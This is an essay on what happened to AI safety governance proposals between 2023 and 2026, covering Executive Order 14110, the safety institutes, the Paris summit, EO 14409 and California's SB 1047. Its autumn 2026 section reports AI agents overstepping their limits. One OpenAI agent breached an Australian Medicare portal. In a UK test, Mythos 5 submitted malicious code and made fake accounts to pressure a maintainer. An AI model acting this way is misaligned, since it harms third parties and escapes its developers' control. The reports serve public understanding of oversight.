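# What happened to AI safety governance proposals after governments turned to innovation and security in 2025

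## What governments were being asked to do before 2025

AI safety governance is the set of rules, tests and agreements that governments use to try to limit harm from advanced AI systems. Most of the proposals that governments took seriously date from the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In that time, the United States, Britain and a group of allied countries backed plans for developers to report to the state, for public bodies to test new models before release, and for countries to agree on which risks were too high. Some American legislators went further and wanted to require companies to have a licence. In 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the main American order on AI, a summit in Paris dropped safety as its theme, and the British and American testing institutes took new names. Some proposals were abandoned, others continued under a different justification, and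 a few were revived in 2026 after AI models became good at hacking.

### The models and the tests

Nearly all of the proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The frontier moves every few months, so American officials wrote their rules around a legal term, "dual-use foundation model". Most people call this frontier AI, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. President Joe Biden defined the term on 30 October 2023 in *Executive Order 14110* (EO 14110; Federal Register, 2023), on which much of American AI policy then rested. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and works across many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks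 that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception.

Nobody can be sure whether a model fits that description until someone has built and examined it, but a developer can estimate before training starts how much computation the training will use. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Biden's order set the default at 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Large computing clusters had a separate threshold, a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running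 at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. The amount of computation is only a proxy for danger, and the order left it to the Commerce Department to revise the thresholds.

In pre-deployment testing, a government or outside body examines a model before its release. The American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a limited period of access in autumn 2024, and reported the results in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and they attacked its safeguards. The model solved 32.5% of the American team's 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. Both teams could usually get past the safeguards, a weakness they had also seen in other AI systems.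 They shared the results with Anthropic, and Anthropic released the model. Neither institute had the power to block the release, and both called the findings preliminary.

### The proposals and who backed them

Many of the American proposals involved EO 14110, in which Biden set out eight principles on safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Each principle had its own section of instructions to federal agencies, most of them with deadlines. The order therefore covered much more than "AI safety" as most researchers use the phrase, including visas for engineers, tenant screening and the pay of workers monitored by software.

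The Commerce Department was responsible for the reporting requirement, which was in the section on safety and security. Developers of dual-use foundation models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the results of their safety tests. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed the companies in January 2024. In September, its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), called for quarterly reports.

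The British government set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first job was to build the means to test powerful new models before launch. The United States followed with its own institute (US AISI) within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both institutes depended on companies agreeing to give them access to their models for testing.

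Governments pursued common risk thresholds through a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024. Unlike a compute threshold, which depends on how much computation went into training, a risk threshold marks the point at which a model's risks would be severe without countermeasures. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work out such thresholds with industry and researchers. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

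Individual US senators proposed licensing, but no government department took it up. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework on 8 September 2023. Its goals included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). A second bipartisan group, led by Mitt Romney, introduced a bill on 19 December 2024 to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill would have required developers to follow standards for cybersecurity and adversarial testing, and would have banned the deployment of risky models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. In Britain, the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate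 the development of the most advanced models but had still not done so a year later, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

The Commerce Department had also restricted exports of advanced chips to China in several rounds, and in January 2024 it proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models on their machines. EO 14110 ordered the department to consult the public on models whose weights anyone can download. These models benefit research, but users can remove their safeguards.

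The last group of measures addressed bias and other social harms. Biden gave tasks to many agencies, including the Justice Department (AI in sentencing and policing), the Labor Department (hiring by federal contractors) and the housing department (tenant screening). The White House budget office (OMB) had to set minimum practices for any federal use of AI that affected people's rights or safety. Much of the method came from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide already in use before the order, which covered misinformation and diversity as well as technical failure.

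### Why the sponsor mattered

At the end of 2024, every proposal on the list had a sponsor, meaning a government body, legislator or international forum with the authority and the will to advance it. The sponsors differed greatly in what they could offer.

An executive order can have the force of law, and a president can issue one without waiting for Congress, but the next president can undo it just as fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), published six months before Trump returned to office, gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order ten months later, George W. Bush restored the requirement, and Barack Obama revoked it again.

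EO 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. Trump had promised during the campaign to rescind it and did so on his first day in office (Frazier, 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*). Three days later he ordered his advisers to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under EO 14110 (Federal Register, 2025).

Whether each measure ended with the order depended on how far it had progressed and what else supported it. David Robusto, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reviewed the measures that month in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*. US AISI survived because Commerce had created it under older powers. Guidance that agencies had already published stayed in circulation. Commerce had proposed the reporting rule and the cloud rule but finished neither,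 so Trump's general freeze on new regulations applied to both. Finished rules could also have been repealed, but that usually takes longer than revoking an order.

| Proposal | Sponsor at the end of 2024 | Footing | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reporting | US Commerce Department | EO 14110 and an unfinished rule | A new president |
| Pre-deployment testing | AISI and US AISI | Decisions by ministers and by Commerce; voluntary access | New priorities in either government, or refusal by a company |
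| Common risk thresholds | The summit series | A ministerial statement without legal force | The next host's agenda |
| Licensing and mandatory review | A few US senators | A framework and a bill | The end of the Congress |
| Controls on chips, cloud access and weights | US Commerce Department | Export rules in force for chips; EO 14110 for most of the rest | New export rules, or a new president |
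| Measures on bias and social harms | White House, OMB and NIST | EO 14110 and a voluntary framework | A new president, or a revision by NIST |

The table includes no statute written for frontier models. In Washington and London, nearly everything depended on the continued support of whoever held office. A president cannot repeal a statute alone, so a duty enacted by Congress would have stayed in force until Congress changed it. The European Union did pass a statute, the AI Act, which regulates the development of the most advanced models as well as their use.

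### Safety, security and innovation

Governments argued for these measures in three ways, and the differences between them explain much of what happened next.

The safety framing presents AI policy as a way to prevent harm from AI systems, whether from accidents, misuse, loss of control or any other cause. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Government's founding paper for its institute, uses this framing. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and the things it planned to test ranged from weapons and hacking to biased outputs and models that deceive their operators.

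Under the security framing, AI policy is a way to defend a state and its citizens against attackers, criminals, weapons and rival powers. Romney's group used this framing for their Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, presents the bill as dealing only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats to the United States.

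The innovation framing presents AI policy as a way to speed up development and adoption and win economic competition. Britain had already used it in its 2022 policy paper on a "pro-innovation approach to regulating AI", which asked existing regulators to use a light touch and to prefer guidance to new burdens. Ritchie and colleagues trace the "pro-innovation" label to 2021, when Boris Johnson's government was looking for economic benefits from leaving the European Union.

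Government documents from 2023 and 2024 show that innovation and security were already priorities alongside safety before Trump returned to office. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president collect information from industry for the sake of national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore had to justify the duty on defence grounds, and its argument in the Federal Register opens with military aircraft, missile launchers and satellites. American defence firms would need the best AI models to stay internationally competitive, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether to "stimulate development" of more. The bureau then turned to reliability and accidents, followed by theft and misuse by adversaries. But it also wanted to see any test results on a model's ability to replicate itself, which is a concern about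 losing control of AI.

This may not reveal much of what officials cared about, because the statute is about defence and any justification under it had to be too. The choice of law also did not win over the other party. Robusto notes that some Republicans in Congress called it a misuse of the act, and he thought the rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form partly because he expected such opposition.

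The summits also combined safety with other goals. Bletchley Park hosted an "AI Safety Summit", but six months later in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be "interrelated goals", and their ministers' statement had a chapter on each. The same documents called the upcoming summit in France the "AI Action Summit", half a year before the American election. France's position had shifted earlier. Jakub Kraus notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025) that in late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although it had proposed such rules some 18 months before. Between the proposal and the reversal, the French start-up Mistral raised 105 million euros.

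Kraus reviews statements by the G7 group of rich democracies and finds that those from 2016 to 2018 focused mostly on AI's benefits. His title describes a retreat, which is fair for 2025, but over this longer period the caution of 2023 and 2024 looks more like an exception than a settled position that governments later departed from.

Most of the proposals could be justified on more than one ground. The British institute's remit covered both safety and security from the start, and its founders also argued that more people would use AI if it were safer. Even the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing plan included a part on national security and international competition, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The measures on bias were the most vulnerable to the 2025 shift in priorities. Biden had justified them on civil rights grounds, and they had no basis in defence law. In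 his first week back in office, Trump gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite its guidance on federal use of AI.

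## How the political window closed in 2025 and partly reopened in 2026

The proposals hardly changed between December 2024 and February 2025. The draft rules, thresholds and testing methods were still available, but several governments no longer wanted to use them. In June 2026 the US government regained some interest in them, under the same president who had revoked EO 14110. Any explanation of why governments lost interest therefore has to allow for its partial return.

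### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a way to think about such turns in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how the US federal government comes to act on some issues and ignores others. He thought that identifying problems, developing options and choosing among them mostly happen separately and in any order, and he called these activities streams. In the textbook account, officials identify a problem, then ask the civil service for options, then choose the best one. Kingdon was building on a 1972 paper that, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), described an organisation as a "garbage can" in which problems, solutions and decision-makers combine unpredictably.

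The problem stream is the set of issues officials are worried about, and they have time for only a few. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), the attention a problem gets does not follow any objective measure of its importance. A sudden event can push an issue to the top of the agenda, but the effect may not last unless the event confirms a fear people already had.

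The policy stream consists of proposals. Researchers, congressional staff, lobbyists and officials often work on these before anyone in power is interested, because a serious proposal takes much longer to prepare than public attention lasts. Other people revise the idea until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to voters and politicians. Kingdon called this "softening", and the result is often a slimmed-down version of the original.

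The politics stream covers whether people in power have the motive and opportunity to act. The national mood and pressure from interest groups affect both, which in many cases arise only after a change of government.

A political window is a period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so a government can adopt the proposal. Most windows close before anyone uses them. In Kingdon's account, advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" until a suitable problem appears.

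The framework is popular and rather loose. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, count more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book. They also cite a review of over 300 studies which found that researchers shared Kingdon's vocabulary but not his definitions. Kingdon wanted to explain how issues reach the agenda, and scholars have only more recently extended his ideas to the ending of policies. With terms this flexible, one can describe almost any outcome afterwards as a window that opened or shut. The framework is still useful for sorting events, because a change in what officials feared is different from a change in what was on offer or in who held power. For frontier AI, the sorting looks roughly like this:

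| | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem for officials | Fast and poorly understood progress after ChatGPT | Falling behind rivals, and regulation itself | AI models that can hack, then AI agents that misbehave |
| Proposals | In preparation, some already in use | Worked out, but many without a sponsor | Available for reuse, with voluntary testing the easiest |
| Politics | Receptive leaders in Washington and London | A US president hostile to AI regulation, and European governments anxious about growth | The same president, open to some oversight and opposed to "robust regulation" |

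### January to July 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, EO 14110, on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). By his own count in the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day. In the list printed in the Federal Register, the AI order appears between orders on Covid vaccination for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation. He gave no specific reason for revoking the AI order, so the revocation alone is weak evidence of his views on testing or reporting.

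His second order, EO 14179 of 23 January, dealt only with AI. Trump wrote in it that AI systems had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan.

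Vice President JD Vance took the message abroad on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would make sure AI created jobs. He also said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

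Vance also questioned the motives of those who wanted rules. He said that companies that already led the market were often the most eager for regulation, and that governments should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. That question is reasonable for any licensing scheme, but it has less force against the reporting duty in EO 14110, since few small companies could afford to train a model above its compute threshold. Vance singled out European laws on online content and data protection for criticism, and neither deals mainly with the dangers of frontier models.

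Vance did leave some room for other measures. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a favourable opinion piece, quotes him as conceding that not all safety concerns "go out the window". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries. A proposal that served those aims could still win support from his administration.

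Three days after the speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said that the institute's work "won't change". In the UK Government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), Kyle presented the new name both as a defence against people who would use AI to attack Britain and as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

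The White House published its action plan on 23 July, almost exactly 180 days after Trump had asked for one. Its full title begins "Winning the Race", and Ford (2025) explains in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the rival is China. The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The tone is triumphant, and in the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* the White House promises that victory will bring "a new era of human flourishing" as well as prosperity and security for Americans.

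The plan also contains the administration's clearest complaint about EO 14110. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy" so early. The word "foreshadowed" suggests that the administration objected at least partly to what might have followed the order. As Kraus points out, the plan does address some risks from AI, even though it says that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome rules.

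### Whether Trump's election closed the window

It is natural to credit or blame the election for all this. Kraus makes a good case for that view and then complicates it.

His evidence begins with the Biden administration's work abroad. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, said that the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers was "built heavily upon" promises companies had made to the White House. American diplomats introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which 193 countries supported. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to limit the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, and their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. Under Trump, these efforts stopped or at least lost priority.

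In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and other measures against countries whose digital taxes or rules harmed American companies, so foreign leaders who wanted to calm relations with Washington had little to gain from a new push for AI regulation. In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety".

Some Republicans had also come to regard the term "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship. Kraus grants that the term sometimes covers misinformation and diversity, and suggests that the administration may have become suspicious of all talk of AI risk because small parts of it touched on those subjects.

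France turned against EU rules on general-purpose AI models a year before Trump won the American election. In a joint paper with Germany and Italy, the French government asked for voluntary self-regulation instead. Kraus connects the reversal to the French AI start-up Mistral. Its co-founder Cédric O had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs and a founding member of President Emmanuel Macron's party. In 2023, O warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. France was also questioning a planned EU directive on AI liability well before Trump won, and the European Commission withdrew that directive in the first half of 2025.

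Commercial pressure was growing in the United States as well. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Google's management had declared a "code red", Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Elon Musk was planning a new AI company. Public optimism about AI products also rose between 2022 and 2024, by ten percentage points in France and Germany and by four in the United States, according to Ipsos polling cited by Kraus.

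The language of AI executives changed in the same period. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts by prominent industry figures from 2017 to 2025. After ChatGPT came out, their writing became more polarised and, on the whole, more confident that technology would solve social problems. This small sample suggests that the industry's tone had begun to change while Biden was still in office, but it cannot show that the executives persuaded any government.

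Rivalry with China also predates Trump's return, as Biden's chip controls show. In autumn 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for highly capable AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the American chipmaker Nvidia suffered record stock market losses. One influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". In Kingdon's terms, officials had found a different problem to worry about. Kraus cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States held about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. The smaller countries that shared the rest may have feared that caution would put them even further behind.

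The dates help to separate these causes. Trump had promised to rescind EO 14110, so his election is enough to explain why the order ended and how quickly. It explains less about licensing, which no government department had taken up even under Biden, and it cannot explain what France did in 2023. Much of what happened elsewhere in 2025 is ambiguous. When the Swedish prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act, he may have been thinking about Washington, European start-ups or both. Nor was Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, following a Republican party line when he backed a federal moratorium on state AI laws after signing a major one in 2024.

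Kraus concludes that Trump was a major cause but could not have produced the change alone, which seems right. The election removed the proposals' most powerful sponsor. Other governments could have taken over some of them, but by then most were also turning to innovation and security for their own reasons.

### Few voters, no party and expensive demands

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, an essay written after the Paris summit, Leicht offers a different explanation, arguing that safety advocates had won in 2023 under conditions that no longer held. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent advocates repeatedly before he founded AISI and hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. Politicians knew then that they did not understand AI, and the few experts who could explain it could add their own recommendations to their briefings. Two years later, politicians thought they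 understood AI and could look up which side an expert had taken in earlier fights over regulation.

After that, advocates needed ordinary political leverage, and Leicht thinks they had very little. Voters tended to support safety rules in polls, but they did not rank AI safety among their top issues. Opponents of regulation could link their position to things voters did care about, such as economic growth, less bureaucracy and American power.

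AI safety advocates also lacked firm support from either party. Republicans associated AI safety with Biden. Democrats had not campaigned on their record in AI regulation, and few of them objected when Vance dismissed AI safety in Paris. Leicht thinks the cause was tied to the Democrats closely enough to be hurt by their loss, but too loosely to benefit when they next win.

Some policies get through Congress without voters or a party behind them because both sides can agree on them quietly. In Leicht's account, this only works if the policy costs little money and has few political drawbacks. Safety measures might slow growth, appear to benefit China, or conflict with a president's promise to deregulate, and any of these gives one side a reason to turn a quiet agreement into a public fight.

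Leicht argues from political experience and does not test the argument against a set of cases, but it fits the American record fairly well. Voluntary testing, which required little of companies and no new law, continued under CAISI, while the reporting rule, which would have placed a duty on companies, stalled. The different legal footing of the two measures also explains part of this outcome. Leicht's account is weaker on timing. Safety advocates were winning in 2023, when they also had no mass following and no party. They did have access to a few receptive leaders then, and the 2024 elections replaced both Sunak and Biden.

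Leicht also warned that the problem might not correct itself. In other fields, accidents force governments to act. Support for nuclear power, for example, fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But AI "could go well up until it goes really badly", and by then it might be too late for a political response.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Anthropic's new model, Mythos, prompted the partial reopening in 2026. It had strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic announced that it was too dangerous to release to the public. The company has remained cautious with later versions, releasing Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 only to cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations that apply for access. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

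Mythos changed the discussion in Washington. Trump first considered an executive order on AI safety, partly in response to the model, but then backed away from it, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). On 2 June 2026 he signed a different one, EO 14409, which asks but does not require companies to let the government examine new frontier models before release.

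Cameron calls this a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. That is true compared with Vance's speech, but the shift looks more modest compared with the voluntary testing of 2024. The difference from 2024 was that Trump put his own authority behind voluntary testing.

He and his officials were still in office, so there had been no change of government, which Kingdon thought a new policy often needs. The problem had changed instead. Hacking was also a danger that this administration could easily accept as real. Vance had spoken in Paris about theft and hostile states, and security was part of the third pillar of the action plan. A model that could break into power companies and hospitals, unlike one that gave biased answers, confirmed a fear that officials already had, and they could respond to it without using the vocabulary of AI safety.

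### Incidents, polls and Trump's statements in autumn 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

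Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident in July, when the UK AI Security Institute tested it with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm and published its analysis in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

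These cases differ from the danger that Mythos had raised in the spring. EO 14409 is largely a defence against people who might use AI to attack computer systems. In the summer incidents, the systems themselves did things that their developers or testers had not wanted, which is much closer to what AISI's founders meant by loss of control in 2023. Governments or the public learned of the Medicare breach and the British test too late for either to have influenced the June order. If they affected American policy at all, they did so in the autumn.

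AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published on 8 October 2026, reports that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

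A bipartisan majority removes one of the obstacles that Leicht described, since a Republican who wants action on AI can now cite support among Republican voters. It doesn't remove another, which is that support for AI safety was widespread but weak. Neither figure shows how people rank AI against prices, immigration or health care. The polls are also hard to compare with the Ipsos results from 2022 to 2024, because people can think that AI products are useful and still want development to slow down.

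Trump's statements on AI shifted repeatedly that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

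These may be contradictions, or a position he was working out in public. From October onwards he accepted that AI carried risks the government should manage. His choice of an intelligence official to lead the work suggests he saw those risks as a security matter. He did not accept that managing them required binding rules, and he kept the race with China as a condition. If that is his position, voluntary and security-focused measures are now politically feasible, but most other proposals still are not. However, he had moved from "hoax" to a task force in 20 days, and he could change his mind again.

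### Events or advocacy

Advocates of government testing made their case throughout 2025, with little visible effect on the White House. Then Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at hacking, and Trump signed an order on pre-release testing. This sequence partly supports the view that events brought about in a few months what advocates had failed to achieve in more than a year.

But Mythos alone was evidently not enough to persuade Trump, because he already knew about the model when he backed away from an earlier order. Cameron does not explain what changed Trump's mind, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to the model and how much to people who argued with him in between.

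The distinction is also less clear than it sounds. Mythos became a political event partly because Anthropic, which has firm views on AI policy, said publicly that it was too dangerous to release. Cairney and Zahariadis stress that problems rarely attract attention unless someone tells a persuasive story about them. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a slowdown or backed the idea, so some of the most prominent advocates were now the heads of the companies whose models had caused the alarm. Vance's warning about incumbents who ask for regulation applies directly to them, though the models' abilities were real whatever the companies' motives.

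Earlier advocacy probably mattered most for the content of the order, because the work of the previous three years seems to have determined the options Trump could choose from. Officials under pressure to respond to Mythos could draw on pre-release testing, which had been discussed since 2023 and which both governments had already practised. The idea had also gone through the kind of softening that Kingdon described, in that it was voluntary, fairly cheap and easy to justify as cyber defence. Events seem to have determined when Trump acted and which danger he addressed.

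The summer's incidents, in which AI agents acted against their developers' wishes, are an argument for proposals that demand more of developers than voluntary testing does, such as reporting duties or outside review with the power to stop a release. Those proposals were as ready as testing was. By late November the incidents had led to a task force and favorable remarks about guardrails from Trump, but the White House had imposed no new duty on any American developer.

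## When a proposal counts as stranded

Many plans for governing AI stalled in 2025, but some of them were already in trouble and others had reached the end of their term. It would exaggerate the effect of the turn to innovation and security to blame it for all of them. A stranded proposal is one that meets four conditions:

1. Its authors had worked it out in enough detail for a government to adopt it.
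2. It had a sponsor.
3. The sponsor dropped it because of the change of framing.
4. No other body with comparable authority took it up.

Several other outcomes can resemble stranding. Decision-makers may reject a proposal because they dislike its design and would have disliked it in any political climate. A proposal may lapse on schedule, as the Romney group's bill did when its Congress ended. A government may rename it and carry on, as Britain did with its AISI, although Kraus points out that the institute gave up its 2023 plan to study bias when it took the new name. A proposal may also lose one sponsor but find another, and so still have a chance of becoming policy. Finally, a government may discard one version of a policy while keeping its aim, as the Trump administration did with Biden's AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports.

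It is hardest to tell whether a proposal was rejected because of the new political framing or on its merits. "This would cost too much innovation" was the slogan of 2025, but it is also an ordinary and sometimes correct objection to regulation. A mention of innovation is therefore not enough to count a proposal as stranded, since nearly every AI law that ever failed would then qualify. A better test is whether a different design could have satisfied the person who rejected it. Someone who objects to a particular compute threshold might accept a bill with another one, so the proposal is stranded only if the objection is to new AI rules in general.

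Four cases near the edge of the definition show how it works:

| Proposal | Detailed enough to adopt? | Sponsor with authority? | Dropped because of the framing? | Left without another sponsor? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Yes | Yes, a state senator | No, the governor vetoed it | No, its author brought a narrower bill | Defeated |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Yes, but many governments disliked the text | Yes, the European Commission | Partly | Mostly | Borderline |
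| British frontier AI bill | No | Yes, the government | Not openly | Unclear | Delayed |
| AI Elections Accord | Yes, as a voluntary pledge | No | No, it expired | Yes | Lapsed |

### California's SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, five weeks before Trump won the election. The bill was specific enough. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. EO 14110 used the same compute threshold.

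The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, assess its risks and accept outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. While the bill was still before the legislature, Assembly staff called its requirements "not onerous" but wanted more work on enforcement, whistleblower protection and the structure of the board.

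Most of Newsom's objections concerned the bill's design. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where and how people used a system, so strict standards would apply even to a large model's most basic functions.

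Newsom did mention that the bill could hurt innovation. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it for that reason, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). But Newsom, at least in his stated reasons, wanted a different bill. He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve".

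Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, was not convinced by the governor's objections to the bill's design. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time for amendments. Perhaps the design objections were a cover for giving in to the industry. Even so, the veto would then be a result of lobbying in California in 2024, and Wiener never abandoned the bill. He introduced a narrower successor, SB 53, in the next session.

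The federal shift bears indirectly on the veto. Newsom cited US AISI's forthcoming guidance on national security risks as an example of the evidence-based work he preferred, so part of his case for waiting relied on a federal programme that lost its political backers four months later.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI. Someone who sues over negligence normally has to prove fault, damage and a causal link between the two. That link is hard to prove when the claimant cannot see how an AI system reached its output. According to Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the proposal allowed courts to presume part of the causal link unless the defendant disproved it, and to order companies to hand over technical documents once a claim looked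 plausible.

The Commission put the directive on a list of 37 planned withdrawals on 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris. Trump's return in January or the Commission's own plans to simplify its rules could have caused the decision. The speech can hardly have done so, because the list must have taken longer than a day to prepare.

However, the directive was in trouble well before then. On 17 October 2024 the Council, where the member states negotiate, circulated comments from fourteen governments. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), France says that at a meeting that May most member states had expressed serious reservations about continuing, and asks again not to resume the talks. France thought that existing national law already gave victims enough help. Czechia found it hard to judge whether the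 rules were necessary when nobody had any experience of such cases. Belgium objected that the scheme was so complicated that it would do little for victims, who would still have to prove most of their case. Later that month Hungary, which was chairing the talks, tried to revive interest in the draft while several countries led by France tried to "torpedo" it, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Low bar for causal link in AI-related damage claims on the table*.

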